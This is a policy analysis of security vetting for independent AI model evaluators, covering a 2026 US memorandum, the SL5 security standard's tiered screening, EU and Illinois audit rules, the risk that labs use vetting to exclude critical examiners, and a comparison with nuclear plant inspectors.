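Whoever keeps the vetting files also has to protect them, because the files would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach and how. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China. If one accrediting body kept the files instead of five separate labs, there would be fewer copies of each, but a single breach could expose most of the field.

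### The June 2026 memorandum

The US government has offered AI companies some help with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the export order against Anthropic, is mainly about using AI in military and intelligence work. It also directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to partner with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and help with personnel vetting. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* describes the effort as voluntary.

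The memorandum does not name evaluators. A commercial tester such as Irregular might count as a private-sector company, and a nonprofit might be able to argue that it does too, but a public university almost certainly could not. The most realistic route for an embedded evaluator is probably through the lab, if the lab's partnership covers everyone who works in its offices. Because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights, an evaluator that the agencies turned down could not use it to challenge them in court.

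The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. They do not have to announce any agreements, so the deadline's passing does not show that anyone has begun vetting lab staff, let alone evaluators. Just Security described the agencies' help as a possibility and suggested that Congress could also override state laws such as California's for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

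The memorandum also orders work on a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems. Evaluators would be obvious candidates. Joining might give some of them a reason to hold a clearance, but it would also tie them more closely to a government that buys and uses the models they test.

### Graduated vetting in the Security Level 5 standard

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with the labs' security staff, wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the first draft of its standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and two people from Irregular, among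 others, though this does not imply endorsement.

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels by the access each job gives, and obligations increase with each level. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for federal clearances.

| Level | Additional checks | Additional obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring |
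| 3 | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Give notice of travel; accept that critical operations need two people's approval |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Follow special rules for handling weights; accept restrictions after leaving |

Companies would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Under the older American clearance system, cleared people typically went five to ten years between thorough reviews, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*. But if a foreign service recruits someone at a random point between two checks, the next check is six and a half months away on average, even at the highest level. Apollo Research's four-month placement at OpenAI would end before the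 first repeat screening.

By this logic, an evaluator with a black-box login would probably need only the lighter checks, while one who reads restricted internal documents might belong at level 3 or 4. Some of the rules for those levels suit employees better than evaluators. Limits on second jobs could stop a specialist from testing models for two competing labs, which is a normal part of the work. An evaluator who reported foreign contacts to the lab would be giving details of their private life to the company they are evaluating.

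Only people at level 5 could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and even they would have to work in pairs. Everyone else, including vendors, would need a level 5 employee beside them the whole time. An evaluator could therefore enter without the deepest vetting, but the lab would have to spare a highly trusted employee to escort them.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the attacker they describe, and list this among their main open questions. Companies may need government help or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois privacy law. If well-funded labs may be unable to vet staff well enough alone, a ten-person nonprofit has little hope of doing so.

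### What European and Illinois rules require

The European rules ask for secure evaluators but leave the details open. The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. In that chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators for many of their models. To qualify, evaluators need relevant expertise, "appropriate" information security protocols and an agreement to protect confidential commercial information. The list does not include staff screening.

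A separate part of the code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. Evaluators' right to adequate access is subject to that requirement, so a company can ask for a check before giving an evaluator access to the weights. The code does not specify who should carry out the check or what it should cover. Most evaluators would not need a check because they only use an interface.

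The code also gives companies a way to avoid outside evaluation. If a company searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and fails to appoint a qualified evaluator, it can go ahead without one but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks. A company that set unreasonable security demands could reject every applicant and use this exception, although the EU's AI Office could question whether the demands were appropriate.

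From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that this goes further than the laws of California and New York. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its published safety framework and meets the law's other requirements, which is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

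The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets auditors see unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents. The developer may require them to work on its premises, restrict their note-taking and forbid copies. The audit provisions do not require anyone to screen the auditor's staff, but the list of permitted security measures is open-ended, so a developer could argue that it may demand background checks.

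The auditor's report must also name everyone who worked on the audit, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Naming the auditors helps outsiders spot conflicts of interest, but it could also give a foreign intelligence service a list of people who have recently read the developer's confidential safety documents. Developers may redact information to protect national security or their own cybersecurity, and could perhaps remove the names on those grounds.

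### The power to refuse an examiner

A lab that can reject individuals can partly choose its own examiners. It might refuse a harsh critic because of a cousin in Shenzhen while accepting a friendlier evaluator with similar relatives. A few refusals could be enough to weaken an assessment. Charnock and colleagues report that METR considered some flaws it found at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of the company's systems. If only one person on a team of six has that knowledge, refusing that person could damage the assessment more than refusing two of the others. Evaluators who expect to be vetted again next year may also soften their criticism.

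Labs already have a cruder version of this power, because they usually choose which organisation to invite and can decline to invite it back. Even in Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor. Vetting therefore reduces independence less than it seems to when a lab can freely choose its evaluator. It reduces independence more when a law or a public promise obliges the lab to admit a particular organisation, because refusing individuals may then be the lab's only way to keep out a critic.

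Having a government rather than the lab vet evaluators protects them from the lab, but governments have interests too. NSPM-11 tells agencies to make frontier models available to national security staff "without delay", and a critical evaluation could delay that. In autumn 2026 the White House also tried to examine new American models before Britain's AI Security Institute did.

Fixed criteria would help most where the question is factual. A false identity or a concealed contract with a foreign military is a clear reason to refuse someone, and it's hard to interpret either broadly enough to exclude a critic. "Foreign influence" is much vaguer and could describe anyone with parents abroad. A lab could apply the same written rule strictly to one person and leniently to another, so the criteria would work better if someone outside the lab applied them.

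Charnock and colleagues want developers to give reasons when they deny evaluators information, and the same rule could apply when developers turn away a person. Having to give reasons would expose weak excuses and let people correct mistakes. If the person really is a spy, the explanation could tip them off, as California's disclosure law can. The developer could then give its reasons to an independent reviewer with a clearance, who would tell the evaluator only whether the refusal was justified.

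Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5220.6* (1992), staff of American defence contractors have a right to contest clearance decisions before an administrative judge, whose ruling an appeal board can review. A similar process could clear an evaluator's name, which matters a great deal in a small field. But the evaluator would still miss a two-week test that ended before the hearing. A lab could also keep an evaluator out of such a test without refusing them, by taking eight weeks to decide.

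Two simpler rules would help with urgent tests. If the lab did not decide within a few days whether to admit someone, that person could start work under escort. If the lab rejected someone, the evaluator, not the lab, would choose the replacement. The lab could still keep out the one person who understood its monitoring system.

Published refusal rates sound like a strong check on abuse, but the numbers are too small. Suppose a fair process refuses 5% of people. The chance that it refuses at least one member of a six-person team is

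1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%

A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of bias, even if the person refused is the lab's best-known critic. A fair process would refuse about five people in 100, and 15 refusals would be very unlikely by chance. One lab might take years to vet 100 evaluators. An accrediting body could do so sooner and publish one refusal figure for the whole field. This would also make it harder for colleagues to work out who had been refused.

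### How nuclear inspectors get in

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigns inspectors to American nuclear plants. The plants cannot choose them, even though the commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. The commission's staff need a federal security clearance, and plants do not have to run their own fingerprint checks on them. Federal regulations require plants to give inspectors the same prompt access as regular employees, provided the inspectors follow the site's security and safety rules.

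The government investigation typically costs a few hundred dollars for a lower-level clearance and several thousand for the highest. It usually takes months and can take much longer. The federal vetting system had a backlog of more than 725,000 investigations in June 2018, according to Intelligence Community News. The commission can plan around such waits because an inspector may stay at one plant for up to seven years. A six-month wait is about 7% of a seven-year posting, but it is longer than Apollo's whole placement at OpenAI.

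American clearances are also generally open only to US citizens, so requiring them would exclude many of the researchers evaluators rely on, including many of Apollo's staff in London. Nuclear inspectors are government employees, which protects them from pressure by the plant but not from political pressure.

The biggest difference is that federal rules require a plant to admit a properly cleared inspector, while no comparable rule would require Anthropic to admit one of METR's six evaluators. A plant that refused could face penalties. If Anthropic refused, METR could object, publish the refusal or withdraw.
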